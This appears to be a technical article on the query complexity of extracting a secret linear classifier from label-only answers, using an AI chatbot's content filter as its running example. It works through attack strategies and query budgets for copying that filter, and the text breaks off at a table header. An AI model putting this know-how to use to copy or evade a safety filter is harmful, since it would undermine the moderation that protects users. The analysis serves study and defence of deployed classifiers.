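# How many label-only queries it takes to recover a secret linear classifier on a public embedding

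## A secret linear classifier on a public encoder

Model extraction means rebuilding a machine-learning model from its responses to queries. A company that offers a classifier over the internet usually keeps the parameters secret and lets customers send inputs and read outputs. A customer who sends enough well-chosen inputs may be able to rebuild the model from those outputs. In *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) call the original model the target and the copy the substitute, and they use fidelity to mean how closely the two match.

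The number of queries needed to copy a classifier depends first on how much of it is secret. Many classifiers have two parts. The larger part is an encoder, a pretrained neural network that turns an input x, such as a sentence or an image, into an embedding z, which is a vector of d numbers. The smaller part is a linear classifier, which takes a weighted sum of the d numbers, adds an intercept, and picks a label by the sign of the result. Encoders are expensive to train, so a service often uses one that someone else has published and trains only the linear part on its own data. Then only the d weights and the intercept are secret, d + 1 numbers in total.

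A chatbot's content filter might run a public encoder with d = 768 on each prompt and compute the score s = w·z + b from a secret weight vector w and intercept b. It returns only a label, "blocked" if s is positive and "allowed" otherwise. Researchers build filters this way. In *NYUAD at ArGuard Shared Tasks*, AlDahoul and Zaki (2026) trained logistic regression, a standard way to fit a linear classifier, to sort Arabic prompts into safe and unsafe. One of the encoders they tried is a published Arabic model with 768-dimensional output. When they sorted the prompts into seven finer categories, the linear method beat random forests on every embedding they tested, and they suggest the relation between embedding and category is probably already close to linear.

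The points where w·z + b = 0 form a hyperplane, a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space containing it. In two dimensions it is a line, and in the filter's embedding space it is a 767-dimensional surface. The filter blocks everything on one side. The vector w is perpendicular to the hyperplane and points to the blocked side, and the hyperplane's distance from the origin is |b|/‖w‖.

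Because the encoder is public, the learner can run it on any prompt and obtain the same z that the service computes. Each prompt and its label therefore give a point in 768 dimensions and the side of the hyperplane it lies on, and the learner only has to locate that hyperplane. The task would be much harder if the encoder were unknown. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that extracts whole networks from labels alone. It takes about d₀ × 2ⁿ × log₂(1/ε) queries, where d₀ is the input dimension, n the number of hidden neurons and ε the precision. Twenty hidden neurons multiply that count by about a million compared with a linear classifier, which has none.

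*Gecko* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the user runs a public encoder locally and the server evaluates only a private predictor, on encrypted embeddings. The paper warns that placing the predictor directly on the encoder's last layer creates a "feature-space shortcut", in which an attacker can learn the map from features to outputs, which may be much simpler than the map from raw inputs to outputs. Gecko therefore feeds the predictor features from several layers, and in the paper's experiments attackers then gained no consistent advantage from reusing the public encoder. The content filter lacks this protection because its classifier sits on the encoder's final output.

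### What labels leave open

A learner who knew the filter's answer at every point of the embedding space still could not determine w and b. For any positive number c, c(w·z + b) has the same sign as w·z + b, so the pair (cw, cb) yields the same label as (w, b) everywhere. Chen and colleagues account for this by defining success as recovering a model equal to c times the original for some fixed c > 0.

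A negative c swaps the two labels, so the attacker also needs to find the sign. For the filter, one labelled point off the hyperplane is enough to determine it. Finding the sign is harder in deeper networks. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) and *Normal Alignment* (2026) both describe attacks that first find a hidden neuron's weights up to an unknown factor and then need a separate step to find the factor's sign.

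The free factor is usually removed by scaling w to length 1. Recovering the classifier then means finding the direction w/‖w‖ and the offset b/‖w‖, which together have 768 degrees of freedom.

The lost factor matters to anyone who wants the classifier's probabilities as well as its labels. Logistic regression converts the score s into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Doubling w and b moves a prompt with s = 0.5 from a 62% probability of being unsafe to 73%, but changes no labels. A copy made from labels can therefore block the same prompts as the original without matching its probabilities. Labels don't reveal the threshold either. If the service blocks only prompts with a probability above 0.9, its labels follow the sign of s − ln 9, or roughly s − 2.2. The learner then recovers the shifted intercept b − 2.2 (up to scale), which is the one needed to copy the labels, but can't separate the threshold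 from the original intercept.

### The same classifier with scores returned

If the service returned the probability r along with the label, extraction would require only school algebra. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, observed that the formula for r can be inverted to give ln(r/(1 − r)) = w·z + b. The learner knows z and can compute the left side, so each answer gives one linear equation in the d + 1 unknowns. d + 1 independent equations are necessary and sufficient to recover w and b exactly, including their scale.

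Here is the calculation for d = 2, with secret values w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5 and three queries.

| Embedding z | Score w·z + b | Returned probability | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.622 | blocked |
| (2, 1) | 2.5 | 0.924 | blocked |
| (1, 3) | −1.5 | 0.182 | allowed |

The learner turns the probabilities back into scores and writes down

- w₁ + w₂ + b = 0.5
- 2w₁ + w₂ + b = 2.5
- w₁ + 3w₂ + b = −1.5

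Subtracting the first equation from the second gives w₁ = 2. Subtracting it from the third gives 2w₂ = −2, so w₂ = −1, and then b = −0.5. The independence condition applies to the extended vectors (1, z). *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2019) states it this way for linear regression. The points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3) would fail the condition because they lie on one line, so the third equation follows from the other two.

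For this calculation, the learner needs to know the vectors but not choose them, so the attack is practical against a service that accepts only text. Zanella-Béguelin, Tople and colleagues (2021), in *Grey-box Extraction of Natural Language Models*, tried it on a sentiment classifier built from BERT-base, a public language encoder with d = 768, and a private linear layer. They sent ordinary sentences from the task's test set, computed the embeddings themselves and solved the equations. After 769 (d + 1) queries, the copy agreed with the original on every validation input.

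That result holds when the service leaves the published encoder frozen. When the service also fine-tuned the encoder, the attackers' embeddings were only approximately right, and agreement fell to 0.83 even with 1,821 queries. Fine-tuning also raised the original model's accuracy from 0.75 to 0.91, so a service may well do it for reasons other than secrecy. A filter on a privately fine-tuned encoder is a harder target than the one considered here.

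The obvious countermeasure is to withhold the score, and Tramèr and colleagues measured how many more queries an attacker then needs. On logistic regression models with at most 112 features, equation-solving with scores took 41 queries on average. With labels only, a line-search method took about 2,050 on average, fifty times as many. Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek had published that method in 2005 for adversarial classifier reverse engineering (ACRE), the problem of finding an input that a classifier accepts and that is close to the one the attacker wants. A second label-only method, which repeatedly retrains a copy and queries points near the copy's boundary, matched the original on over 99% of tested inputs after 827 queries on average. Multiplying the content filter's 769 queries by fifty gives about 38,000, but this is only a first guess at the scale, since the factor depends on the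 precision and the method.

### Candidates and kinds of query

The count rises because the labels in the table establish only that w₁ + w₂ + b and 2w₁ + w₂ + b are positive and that w₁ + 3w₂ + b is not. The original satisfies these conditions, but so does the classifier with w = (0, −1) and b = 2, whose weight vector points 63 degrees away. The set of all classifiers consistent with the answers is called the version space. Each new label adds one linear inequality in (w, b), and a learner narrows the space by querying points where the remaining candidates disagree. At z = (0, 1) the original's score is −1.5 and the second classifier's is 1, so the answer "allowed" eliminates the second classifier, along with every other candidate that would have blocked the point. The doubled pair w = (4, −2), b = −1 survives this query and all others. The version space is a cone, so queries can narrow it,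 but it always contains the whole ray through each of its members.

How fast the cone narrows depends heavily on which points the learner may query. With a chosen-point query, called a membership query in learning theory, the learner can ask for the label of any vector, including one that no natural input produces. With a pool query, the learner must pick from a fixed collection of unlabelled real inputs, such as 100,000 prompts gathered from the web. The learner can skip prompts whose labels follow from earlier answers, but cannot ask about a point outside the pool.

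A learner with a text interface can type anything but cannot directly control the embedding, and there may be no prompt that produces the wanted vector. Chandrasekaran and colleagues raise this problem for classifiers that work in a transformed feature space, where a query is sound only if some real input maps to it. Tramèr and colleagues distinguish direct queries, which supply the feature vector itself, from indirect queries, which pass through the service's feature extractor. Clients can send direct queries when they compute the features locally, as in Gecko. Wei and colleagues assume that users submit only embeddings of valid inputs and exclude chosen vectors from their threat model, so their security results do not cover a user who submits such vectors.

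### Every chosen-point learner is an extraction attack

Query complexity, which Chandrasekaran and colleagues write as q(ε, δ), is the number of answered queries a learner needs for its output to have error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, whichever classifier in the class is the true one. They define an extraction attack in nearly the same terms. An attacker who knows the class of models sends at most q queries to the service and outputs a copy. The attack succeeds if the copy's error is at most ε.

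Their observation is that any learner using chosen-point queries is also an extraction attack, with the same query count and with success probability at least 1 − δ. The proof has one step. Let the attacker run the learner, forward each of its queries to the service and hand back each label. The learner then receives exactly the answers its guarantee assumes, so

Pr[the attack succeeds] = Pr[the learner's output has error at most ε] ≥ 1 − δ.

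Conversely, an attack that works against every classifier in the class, from labels alone, is by definition a learner. Lower bounds on learning therefore also apply to attacks. If no learner can find a hyperplane with fewer than a given number of chosen-point queries, no attacker can guarantee to do so either. Decades of results on learning halfspaces (another name for linear classifiers) therefore apply to the content filter, to the extent that its interface permits the queries they use.

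Much of that theory concerns homogeneous classifiers, which have no intercept (b = 0). For example, Chandrasekaran and colleagues cite an algorithm by Alabdulmohsin and co-authors that in experiments recovered a homogeneous classifier with approximately 2d log(1/ε) queries. The filter has an intercept, but a learner can treat (w, b) as a homogeneous weight vector in d + 1 = 769 dimensions. To query a 769-dimensional point (v, c) with c > 0, the learner sends the vector v/c, whose score w·(v/c) + b has the same sign as w·v + bc. For c < 0, it sends v/c and reverses the answer. It can't query points with c = 0, but it can approximate them with a very small c if the service accepts very long vectors.

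### What the count depends on

Estimating the number of queries for a particular filter from these results requires five facts about it. The dimension d is the easiest to find, since anyone can read it off the encoder's output. AlDahoul and Zaki alone worked with embeddings of 768, 1,536, 2,560 and 3,072 numbers. The precision ε defines how close a copy must be, so it requires a choice of error measure. For example, requiring the two weight vectors to be within one degree of each other is different from requiring the two classifiers to disagree on at most 1% of real prompts.

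The third is the rare-label share p, the share of inputs that receive the less common label. A learner who has seen only "allowed" inputs can't start locating the hyperplane, because that requires a point on each side. p depends on the stream of inputs as well as the classifier. In AlDahoul and Zaki's data, the less common label was "safe", which applied to about 20% of the training prompts but half of the final test set. The shift hurt their classifier badly enough that they replaced it with a nearest-neighbour rule for the test. On an ordinary chatbot, the rare label would presumably be "unsafe", with a share far below 20%.

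Another question is whether the learner can send arbitrary vectors, arbitrary text, or only prompts from a pool. The last question is whether the labels are noisy. The equivalence between learners and attacks assumes that the service always labels each point by the sign of w·z + b. This assumption fails, near the hyperplane or everywhere, if the service sometimes answers at random or its encoder rounds its output differently from the learner's copy.

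## How precise a copy must be, and the fewest queries that allow it

An attacker who wants to predict the content filter's decisions needs a copy that gives the same labels on ordinary prompts, while one who wants the weights needs a copy whose weight vector points in nearly the same direction. A copy can do well on one measure and badly on the other. In the ACRE problem, the attacker needs only one input that the classifier accepts and that is close to the input the attacker would ideally send.

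### Angle, distance and disagreement

The angular error θ is the angle between the original weight vector w and the copy's weight vector w′:

cos θ = w·w′ / (‖w‖ ‖w′‖)

The angle θ doesn't depend on the lengths of the vectors, which labels don't reveal. A perfect copy has θ = 0, and a copy with the two labels swapped has θ = π.

Some papers instead scale both vectors to length 1 and use the distance between them, which Chandrasekaran and colleagues call the geometric error. In *Binary Iterative Hard Thresholding Converges with Optimal Number of Measurements*, Matsumoto and Mazumdar (2022) write this distance as √(2(1 − cos θ)), which equals 2 sin(θ/2). For θ = 0.5 radians the distance is 0.495. Below 0.1 radians the distance and the angle differ by less than 0.05%, so a bound on one is practically a bound on the other.

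Disagreement is the share of inputs on which the copy and the original give different labels, so it depends on the input distribution. The simplest case is a homogeneous classifier (b = 0) and a distribution that is the same in every direction, such as a Gaussian with equal variance in all coordinates. Only the part of z that lies in the plane of w and w′ affects either label. In that plane, the two boundaries are lines that cross at angle θ, and the classifiers disagree in two opposite wedges of angle θ. Together the wedges cover 2θ of the full 2π, so the disagreement is θ/π. A one-degree error changes the label on one prompt in 180, and a disagreement of 1% corresponds to an error of 1.8 degrees.

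The formula changes for other distributions, though often not by much. Zhang (2018), in *Efficient active learning of sparse halfspaces*, quotes a result of Balcan and Long that angle and disagreement stay within constant factors of each other for isotropic log-concave distributions. Isotropic means that the mean is zero and the variance is 1 in every direction. Log-concave distributions include Gaussians and uniform distributions on convex bodies.

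Chandrasekaran and colleagues argue that disagreement is the wrong measure for a learner that makes up its own queries, because those queries are unrelated to the distribution of real inputs. That is a good reason to analyse the learner in terms of angles. But the filter's owner cares about real prompts, so the angle still has to be converted into a rate of disagreement on them.

### Embeddings that vary more in some directions

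The coordinates of a real embedding differ in variance. Suppose an embedding z is Gaussian with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ. Then z = Σ^½ g, where g is a Gaussian vector with equal variance in every direction. Since w·z = (Σ^½ w)·g, the classifier w gives z the same label that Σ^½ w gives g. The disagreement between w and its copy w′ is therefore the angle between Σ^½ w and Σ^½ w′, divided by π.

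In two dimensions with Σ = diag(1, 0.01), the second coordinate has a tenth of the first one's standard deviation. Suppose the original is w = (1, 0) and the copy is off by 0.5 radians, about 29 degrees, so that w′ = (0.878, 0.479). Multiplying by Σ^½ = diag(1, 0.1) leaves w unchanged and moves w′ to (0.878, 0.048), which reduces the angle between them to 0.055 radians. The two classifiers therefore disagree on about 1.7% of inputs, compared with 15.9% if the variances were equal. The disagreement is small because the copy puts too much weight on a coordinate that hardly varies, so the error rarely changes a label.

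The angle can also understate how often the copy disagrees with the original. If the original is w = (0, 1), which relies entirely on the coordinate that hardly varies, the same error of 0.5 radians produces 44% disagreement. The angle between weight vectors therefore doesn't show on its own whether a copy is good or useless.

### Boundaries away from the centre

The formula θ/π also assumes that the boundary passes through the centre of the distribution. If the embeddings are Gaussian, a filter that blocks 1% of prompts has its boundary about 2.33 standard deviations from the mean. For a boundary t standard deviations out, a copy with the right offset and a small angular error θ disagrees with the original on about (θ/π)·exp(−t²/2) of inputs, when all directions have equal variance. With t = 2.33 and θ = 0.1, that is about 0.2%, compared with 3.2% for a boundary through the centre.

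A disagreement of 0.2% makes the copy look better than it is. The filter blocks only 1% of prompts, so 0.2% is equal to a fifth of the share it blocks, and a copy that allowed every prompt would disagree on only 1%. When one label is rare, ε has to be well below that label's share p to be meaningful.

### Counting the possible copies

Counting the different copies a learner can produce gives a lower bound on the number of queries it needs. We assume that the classifier is homogeneous and the learner is deterministic, meaning it always makes the same choices after the same answers. Each answer is one of two labels, so q queries have at most 2^q possible sequences of answers. The learner outputs one copy for each sequence, so it can produce at most 2^q different copies.

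The true weight vector, scaled to length 1, can be any point on the unit sphere in d dimensions. To guarantee an angular error of at most θ, every point of the sphere must lie within θ of one of the learner's possible outputs. The points within θ of an output form a cap, so the 2^q caps must together cover the sphere.

A cap's share of the sphere is easy to bound when θ is at most 90 degrees. The rim of the cap is a circle (or its higher-dimensional equivalent) of radius sin θ. The cap fits inside a hemisphere of radius sin θ built on that rim. Both surfaces are convex, so the inner one has the smaller area. A sphere of radius sin θ has (sin θ)^(d−1) times the area of the unit sphere, so the cap holds at most half of (sin θ)^(d−1) of the unit sphere. Covering requires

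2^q × ½ (sin θ)^(d−1) ≥ 1,

and taking logarithms gives

q ≥ (d − 1) log₂(1/sin θ) + 1.

The table shows the bound, rounded up to whole queries.

| Dimension d | θ = 0.1 (5.7°) | θ = 0.01 (0.57°) | θ = 0.0001 (0.0057°) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 211 | 420 | 839 |
| 768 | 2,551 | 5,097 | 10,193 |
| 4,096 | 13,615 | 27,208 | 54,415 |

In the simple case where disagreement is θ/π, the copy and the secret classifier label one input in 31 differently in the first column, one in 314 in the second and one in 31,416 in the third.

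In this table, the query count grows more slowly with precision than with dimension. Making the copy a hundred times more precise, from 0.01 to 0.0001, only doubles the count. Halving the permitted error θ shrinks each cap by a factor of about 2^(d−1), and it takes d − 1 more answers to make up for that. A direction in d dimensions has d − 1 independent coordinates, each of which then needs one more binary digit, and each digit takes at least one answer. For the content filter, with d = 768, each halving of the error requires at least 767 more queries.

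The filter's intercept changes little. Treating (w, b) as a homogeneous vector in 769 dimensions, as before, adds one more log₂(1/sin θ), or about seven queries at θ = 0.01. The angle is then the one between the extended vectors.

The same formula works for a limit on disagreement. If the embeddings are Gaussian with mean zero and covariance Σ, a homogeneous copy has disagreement ε when the angle between its weight vector and the secret one, after both are multiplied by Σ^½, is πε. For ε = 1% and d = 768, the bound is 3,831 queries. The bound doesn't depend on Σ as long as the embeddings vary in every direction, because Σ^½ w can then point anywhere. If the embeddings span only r dimensions, r replaces d, so an encoder with 768 outputs may be easier to attack than its output size suggests.

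### How much room the bound leaves

The counting argument requires only that each question have two possible answers, so it holds whatever the learner asks. *Active Learning Using Arbitrary Binary Valued Queries* (Kulkarni, Mitter and Tsitsiklis, 1990) studies a learner who may ask any yes/no question, such as "is the third weight positive?" It defines N(ε) as the smallest number of balls of radius ε that cover the set of candidates. For a deterministic learner, log₂ N(ε) questions, rounded up, are necessary and sufficient. The learner fixes a list of N(ε) candidates, at least one of which is within ε of every other candidate, and halves the list with each question.

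By a standard construction, at most (1 + 2/ε)^d balls of radius ε are enough to cover the unit sphere. For d = 768 and ε = 0.01, a learner who could ask any yes/no question would therefore need at most about 5,900 of them. The lower bound in the table is 5,097, so a better counting argument could raise it by at most 16%. If label queries need to exceed the lower bound by more than that, it can only be because the learner is limited to asking which side of the hyperplane a point lies on.

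That restriction adds few queries for a homogeneous classifier. *Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma, 2025) cites several algorithms that need on the order of d log(1/ε) labels when the inputs follow a Gaussian or another well-behaved distribution, and the most efficient attacks come close to the bound in experiments. If the classifier has an intercept and one label is rare, finding a first example of that label takes additional queries.

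Randomness does not help the learner much either. If the learner may make random choices and fail with probability δ, its chance of success, averaged over all directions of w, is at most the share of the sphere that its 2^q caps cover. This lowers the bound by log₂(1/(1 − δ)), so allowing the learner to fail half the time lowers the bound by only one query. The calculation gives an owner no reason to expect that attackers will need many more queries to be *sure* of a good copy.

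### What an attacker knows beforehand

The table assumes that the attacker starts with no idea of w. In practice, anyone can download the same encoder, collect public examples of safe and unsafe prompts, and train a classifier before sending a single query. If that classifier is within an angle θ₀ of the filter's, the caps only have to cover a larger cap of angle θ₀. Its area is at least (sin θ₀/sin θ)^(d−1) times that of a small cap, so for θ < θ₀ ≤ 90°

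q ≥ (d − 1) log₂(sin θ₀/sin θ).

With d = 768 and a target of θ = 0.01, knowing w to within 0.1 radians lowers the bound from 5,097 queries to 2,547. Knowing it to within 1 radian (57 degrees) lowers the bound only to 4,905. A 57-degree cap covers less than one part in 2^191 of the sphere, but 192 answers can narrow w down as much.

The same formula works for disagreement if the angles are measured after multiplication by Σ^½. Suppose that, before sending any queries, the attacker has a classifier that agrees with the filter on 90% of prompts, and the target is 99%. Under the same Gaussian assumptions, the bound falls by about a third, from 3,831 queries to 2,530. A query limit based on an attacker who starts from nothing would therefore be 1,301 queries too high.

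More detailed knowledge can be expressed as a probability distribution over weight vectors. The relevant count is then the approximate covering number, which is the number of small balls needed to cover most of the probability. *Recovery Guarantees for Posterior Sampling of One-Bit Compressed Sensing* (2026) shows that this number governs how many one-bit measurements are necessary and sufficient for arbitrary priors. The paper proves its lower bound only for measurements that don't adapt to earlier answers. For learners that do adapt, the counting argument gives a simpler bound. The 2^q possible outputs must still cover most of the probability, so q is at least the logarithm of the covering number.

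### Sparse weights and few-bit weights

A classifier may use only t of the d embedding coordinates and give the others a weight of zero. An attacker who knows this must find which coordinates are used and then their weights. For t = 20 and d = 768 there are about 2^130 possible sets of coordinates, so identifying the right one takes at least about 130 answers. By the covering bound, finding the direction of the weights within that set to θ = 0.01 takes at least 128 more. The combined minimum is roughly 260 answers, a twentieth of the count for dense weights.

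Published results support both parts of this estimate. *Information-Theoretic Bounds for Adaptive Sparse Recovery* (2014) proves that finding the right set of coordinates takes on the order of t log(d/t) one-bit answers, even when each query may depend on earlier answers. Zhang describes how to combine two known methods, one that finds the set and one that learns the weights within it, for a total of about t(ln d + ln(1/ε)) chosen-point queries, up to smaller factors. However, ordinary logistic regression gives nearly every coordinate some weight, and sparse classifiers appear mainly when the owner trains with a penalty designed to produce zeros.

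Storing the weights in fewer bits to save memory also leaves fewer possible classifiers to tell apart. If the service stores each of 768 weights in 8 bits, there are at most 2^6,144 possible weight vectors, and by the result of Kulkarni and colleagues, 6,144 unrestricted yes/no questions would identify the right one exactly. The figure of 10,193 for θ = 0.0001 no longer applies, since it assumes that the weights can take any value. With 4-bit weights, 3,072 questions would be enough, fewer than the 5,097 in the table for θ = 0.01. Recovery by label queries may take somewhat more, because not every yes/no question can be posed as a label query.

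### More than two labels

A linear classifier with k classes has a weight vector and an intercept for each class and returns the class with the highest score. That makes k(d + 1) numbers, but labels can't determine all of them. Adding the same vector and the same constant to every class changes no comparison between scores, which removes d + 1 numbers. The overall scale is lost too, as with two classes, which removes one more. The number of free parameters is

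(k − 1)(d + 1) − 1.

For k = 2 this gives d = 768, the number of degrees of freedom in the original filter. For a filter with seven categories, like the one AlDahoul and Zaki trained, it gives 4,613.

Each answer is also worth more, because there are now k^q possible sequences of answers. The covering argument becomes

q ≥ [((k − 1)(d + 1) − 1) log₂(1/sin θ) + 1] / log₂ k,

where θ is the angle between the two complete sets of parameters, after removing the shift that all classes share. For seven classes and θ = 0.01 the bound is about 10,900 queries. The seven-class filter has six times as many free parameters as the two-class filter, but the bound only doubles. It is also more optimistic about the attacker than the two-class bound, since an answer carries the full log₂ 7 = 2.8 bits only if all seven labels are equally likely.

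### Queries chosen in advance

All these bounds are for a learner who can choose each query based on earlier answers. Chandrasekaran and colleagues compare this learner with one who must choose every query beforehand, using the one-dimensional case, where the classifier is a threshold on a line. Locating the threshold to within 1% of an interval takes seven queries if each one halves the remaining stretch, but about a hundred, spread along the whole interval, if they must all be chosen beforehand.

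Signal processing researchers have studied the d-dimensional version as one-bit compressed sensing since 2008. A device records only the sign of a·x for an unknown signal x and a series of known vectors a. Here the signal is the weight vector w, and the vectors a are the queries. Most of this work assumes a sparse signal, but the results also cover the dense case.

Each query z divides the sphere of possible weight vectors in two, along the plane perpendicular to z. A set of queries cuts the sphere into cells, and the labels identify the cell that contains the secret vector w. If the queries are fixed in advance, there are far fewer cells than sequences of labels. In two dimensions, for example, three lines through the origin make six sectors, but three labels have eight possible sequences. *Robust 1-Bit Compressive Sensing via Binary Stable Embeddings of Sparse Vectors* (Jacques, Laska and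 colleagues, 2011) uses this fact to derive a lower bound on the error. For K non-zero weights and M queries, the worst-case distance between the estimate and the truth is at least K/(2eM + 2K^1.5), for any choice of queries and any method of estimating w from the labels.

Putting the exact number of cells into the covering argument gives a bound that is easier to compare with the table. In d dimensions, q planes through the origin make at most 2(e(q − 1)/(d − 1))^(d−1) cells when q ≥ d. The learner has one output per cell, so this number replaces 2^q, and the condition becomes

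q ≥ (d − 1)/(e sin θ) + 1.

The precision now enters directly and not through a logarithm. For d = 768:

| Angular error θ | Adaptive queries, at least | Queries fixed in advance, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2,551 | 2,828 |
| 0.01 | 5,097 | 28,218 |
| 0.0001 | 10,193 | about 2.8 million |

The two bounds are close for a rough copy, but at θ = 0.0001 a learner that can't adapt its queries needs at least 277 times the adaptive minimum.

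Most fixed queries become useless as the region where the secret weight vector w must lie shrinks. Jacques and colleagues note that a random Gaussian query separates two weight vectors with probability θ/π, where θ is the angle between them. When a copy is 0.01 radians from the original, the two disagree on only about one random query in 314. An adaptive learner can avoid the other 313 by choosing queries perpendicular to its current estimate, so that the dividing plane passes through the remaining region.

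Random queries achieve the best possible rate for queries fixed in advance, up to logarithmic factors. Jacques and colleagues prove that with enough of them, *any* classifier consistent with all the labels is close to the original. For 768 dense weights, a distance of 0.01 and a 1% chance of failure, their formula gives about 6.6 million queries. But finding a consistent sparse classifier can be computationally hard. Matsumoto and Mazumdar analysed a simple method that starts from a random vector, adds a correction for every query it mislabels, keeps only the k largest weights and repeats. They showed that it needs on the order of k/ε queries, up to logarithmic factors, which is optimal. However, the constants in their guarantee are so large that it requires more than ten billion queries for the filter. Only the rate is informative here, and the true requirement could be anywhere between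 28,218 queries and millions.

*Improved Bounds for Universal One-Bit Compressive Sensing* (Acharya, Bhattacharyya and Kamath, 2017) strengthened the lower bound for exactly sparse weights to the order of k log(n/k) + k/ε, where n is the full dimension. This bound holds at every precision, whereas the bound of Jacques and colleagues is informative only when the number of queries is well above k^1.5. Knowing that most weights are zero still helps a non-adaptive learner a great deal, because k/ε replaces n/ε.

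Weights that are small but not exactly zero help much less. *Near-Optimal Lower Bounds on One-Bit Compressed Sensing of Approximately Sparse Signals* (Chen, Mazumdar and Yuan, 2026) considers vectors of length 1 whose absolute entries sum to at most √k. With m random Gaussian queries, the best possible worst-case error is on the order of (k/m)^(1/3) or n/m, whichever is smaller, again up to logarithms. The second expression is the rate for dense weights. For n = 768 and k = 20, ignoring constants, the two are equal at about 4,800 queries, where the error is still about 0.16. Beyond that point approximate sparsity no longer improves the rate, so an attacker using random queries benefits from it only when making a crude copy.

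A learner can escape these limits by adapting only between batches of queries. In *Exponential decay of reconstruction error from binary measurements of sparse signals*, Baraniuk, Foucart and colleagues (2014) describe a scheme whose first batch gives a rough estimate of the signal. The scheme then shifts the thresholds of the next batch so that its planes pass near that estimate, measures the difference between estimate and signal, and repeats on a scale half as large. The error falls exponentially with the number of measurements. They note that no method can improve on this dependence, since an error of γ requires at least s log₂(1/γ) bits for s non-zero entries. A learner with chosen-point queries can reproduce a shifted threshold by adding a multiple of its current estimate to each query vector. At one halving per batch, an error of 0.01 takes around ten batches. An attacker could therefore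 send hundreds of queries at once, from many accounts, and pause to recompute only a few times.

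## Finding a first example of the rarer label

If every query comes back "allowed", the learner knows little about where the filter's boundary lies. The allowed side of a hyperplane is convex, meaning that every point between two allowed points is also allowed. The answers settle the labels inside the convex hull of the queried points, the smallest convex set that contains them. For any point outside the hull, some hyperplane separates it from all the queries, so the answers fit both a filter that blocks the point and one that allows it. In 768 dimensions, a new prompt almost always falls outside the hull of a few thousand others.

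The simplest way to find the rare label is to send random inputs. If the rare label has share p, then q random inputs all receive the common label with probability (1 − p)^q. For p = 0.001, the learner has an even chance of seeing the rare label after 693 queries and a 95% chance after 2,995. On average it takes 1/p queries, or 1,000 here. These numbers grow roughly in proportion to 1/p, so a label ten times as rare takes about 6,932 queries for an even chance.

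The learner can decide when to stop without knowing p. After 2,995 "allowed" answers in a row, it can be 95% confident that p is below 0.001. If the copy may disagree with the filter on 0.1% of inputs, a copy that allows everything is then accurate enough. The search therefore takes on the order of min(1/p, 1/ε) queries, where ε is the permitted disagreement.

### The two parts of the lower bound

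Choosing queries carefully doesn't always make the rare label quicker to find. Dasgupta (2005) showed this in *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning*, using inputs spread around a circle. He considered 1/ε possible classifiers, each giving the rare label to a different arc that holds a fraction ε of the inputs. The arcs don't overlap, so each common label rules out only one classifier. A learner must query about half of the arcs to identify the right one with probability one half, however many unlabelled inputs it has.

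Dasgupta also gave a method for this circle. It first queries random points until both labels have appeared, which takes on the order of 1/p queries. It then finds the two ends of the rare arc by repeated halving, which takes on the order of log(1/ε) more queries, however rare the label is.

In d dimensions, the lower bound is on the order of min(1/p, 1/ε) + d log(1/ε). Diakonikolas and colleagues credit the whole sum to Dasgupta, but in his paper he argues only for the first term. The second term is the counting bound of Kulkarni and colleagues, which *Fast Quantum Algorithms for Learning Linear Threshold Functions* (2026) derives again for Gaussian inputs.

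For the content filter, the counting bound was 5,097 queries at an angular error of 0.01. With p = 0.001, finding a first blocked prompt adds about 1,000 queries on average. The search takes more queries than the counting bound only when the filter blocks fewer than about one prompt in 5,000.

### Queries of ordinary length

Suppose every query must lie on a sphere, and the filter blocks a cap that covers a fraction p of the sphere's surface and is centred in a uniformly random direction. A deterministic learner follows a fixed sequence of queries until the first "blocked" answer, because every answer before then is "allowed". Each query in the sequence lies in the cap with probability p, so the probability that at least one of the first r queries does is at most pr.

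This argument, which Diakonikolas and colleagues trace to several earlier papers, implies that when p = 0.001, no strategy can have an even chance of seeing a blocked point in fewer than 500 queries. Random querying takes 693 queries for the same chance, so choosing queries cleverly can reduce the number of queries by at most 28%.

In this argument, p is the share of the sphere that the filter blocks. If real embeddings cluster in one region, a filter that blocks 0.1% of real prompts may block a much larger share of the sphere. A learner who can submit arbitrary vectors would then find a blocked one sooner.

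Diakonikolas and colleagues also cite *The Power of Comparisons for Actively Learning Linear Classifiers* (Hopkins, Kane and Lovett, 2019) for lower bounds on both the sphere and the solid ball, but its June 2020 version states only the bound for the ball. For inputs spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball, with queries confined to it, a learner needs on the order of (1/ε)^((d−1)/(d+1)) labels when ε is small enough. The proof packs the ball with non-overlapping caps, each containing a 2ε share of its volume, and picks one at random as the rare region. A learner who leaves several caps unqueried must guess among them.

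In two dimensions the exponent is 1/3, because points on the rim of a disc are unusually informative. Nineteen evenly spaced points on the rim are enough to detect any region a line cuts off that holds at least 0.1% of the disc. Random points inside the disc would take 1,000 queries on average to find a region holding exactly 0.1%. The rim's advantage fades as the dimension grows, because nearly all of a high-dimensional ball's volume lies close to its surface. For d = 768 the exponent is 0.997.

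However, the bound has an unspecified constant that depends on d, and it isn't useful for the filter at p = 0.001, because in 768 dimensions a cap with 0.1% of the ball's volume is so wide that only two fit without overlapping. The argument with a single random cap doesn't have this problem.

Hopkins and colleagues also show that a rare label adds to the number of queries only when the learner is limited to label queries. Suppose the service revealed which of two inputs, z and z′, had the higher score. The answer would give the sign of w·(z − z′), which doesn't involve the intercept, so the learner could work out the direction of w without seeing a blocked prompt. For log-concave distributions, the paper gives a method that combines comparisons with labels and needs only about d log(1/ε) queries, up to smaller factors. A rare label would therefore not protect a service that sorts flagged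 and unflagged items by risk, even if it returned no scores.

### Queries far from the origin

If the service accepts vectors of any length and always answers by the sign of w·z + b, the learner can find the rare label almost immediately. Multiplying a query z by k changes its score to k(w·z) + b, so the intercept b matters less as k grows. For Gaussian embeddings with mean zero and equal variance in every direction, a filter with p = 0.001 has its boundary 3.09 standard deviations from the mean. It blocks a random embedding multiplied by k with probability Φ(−3.09/k), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal.

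| Length relative to an ordinary embedding | Share blocked | Average queries until one is blocked |
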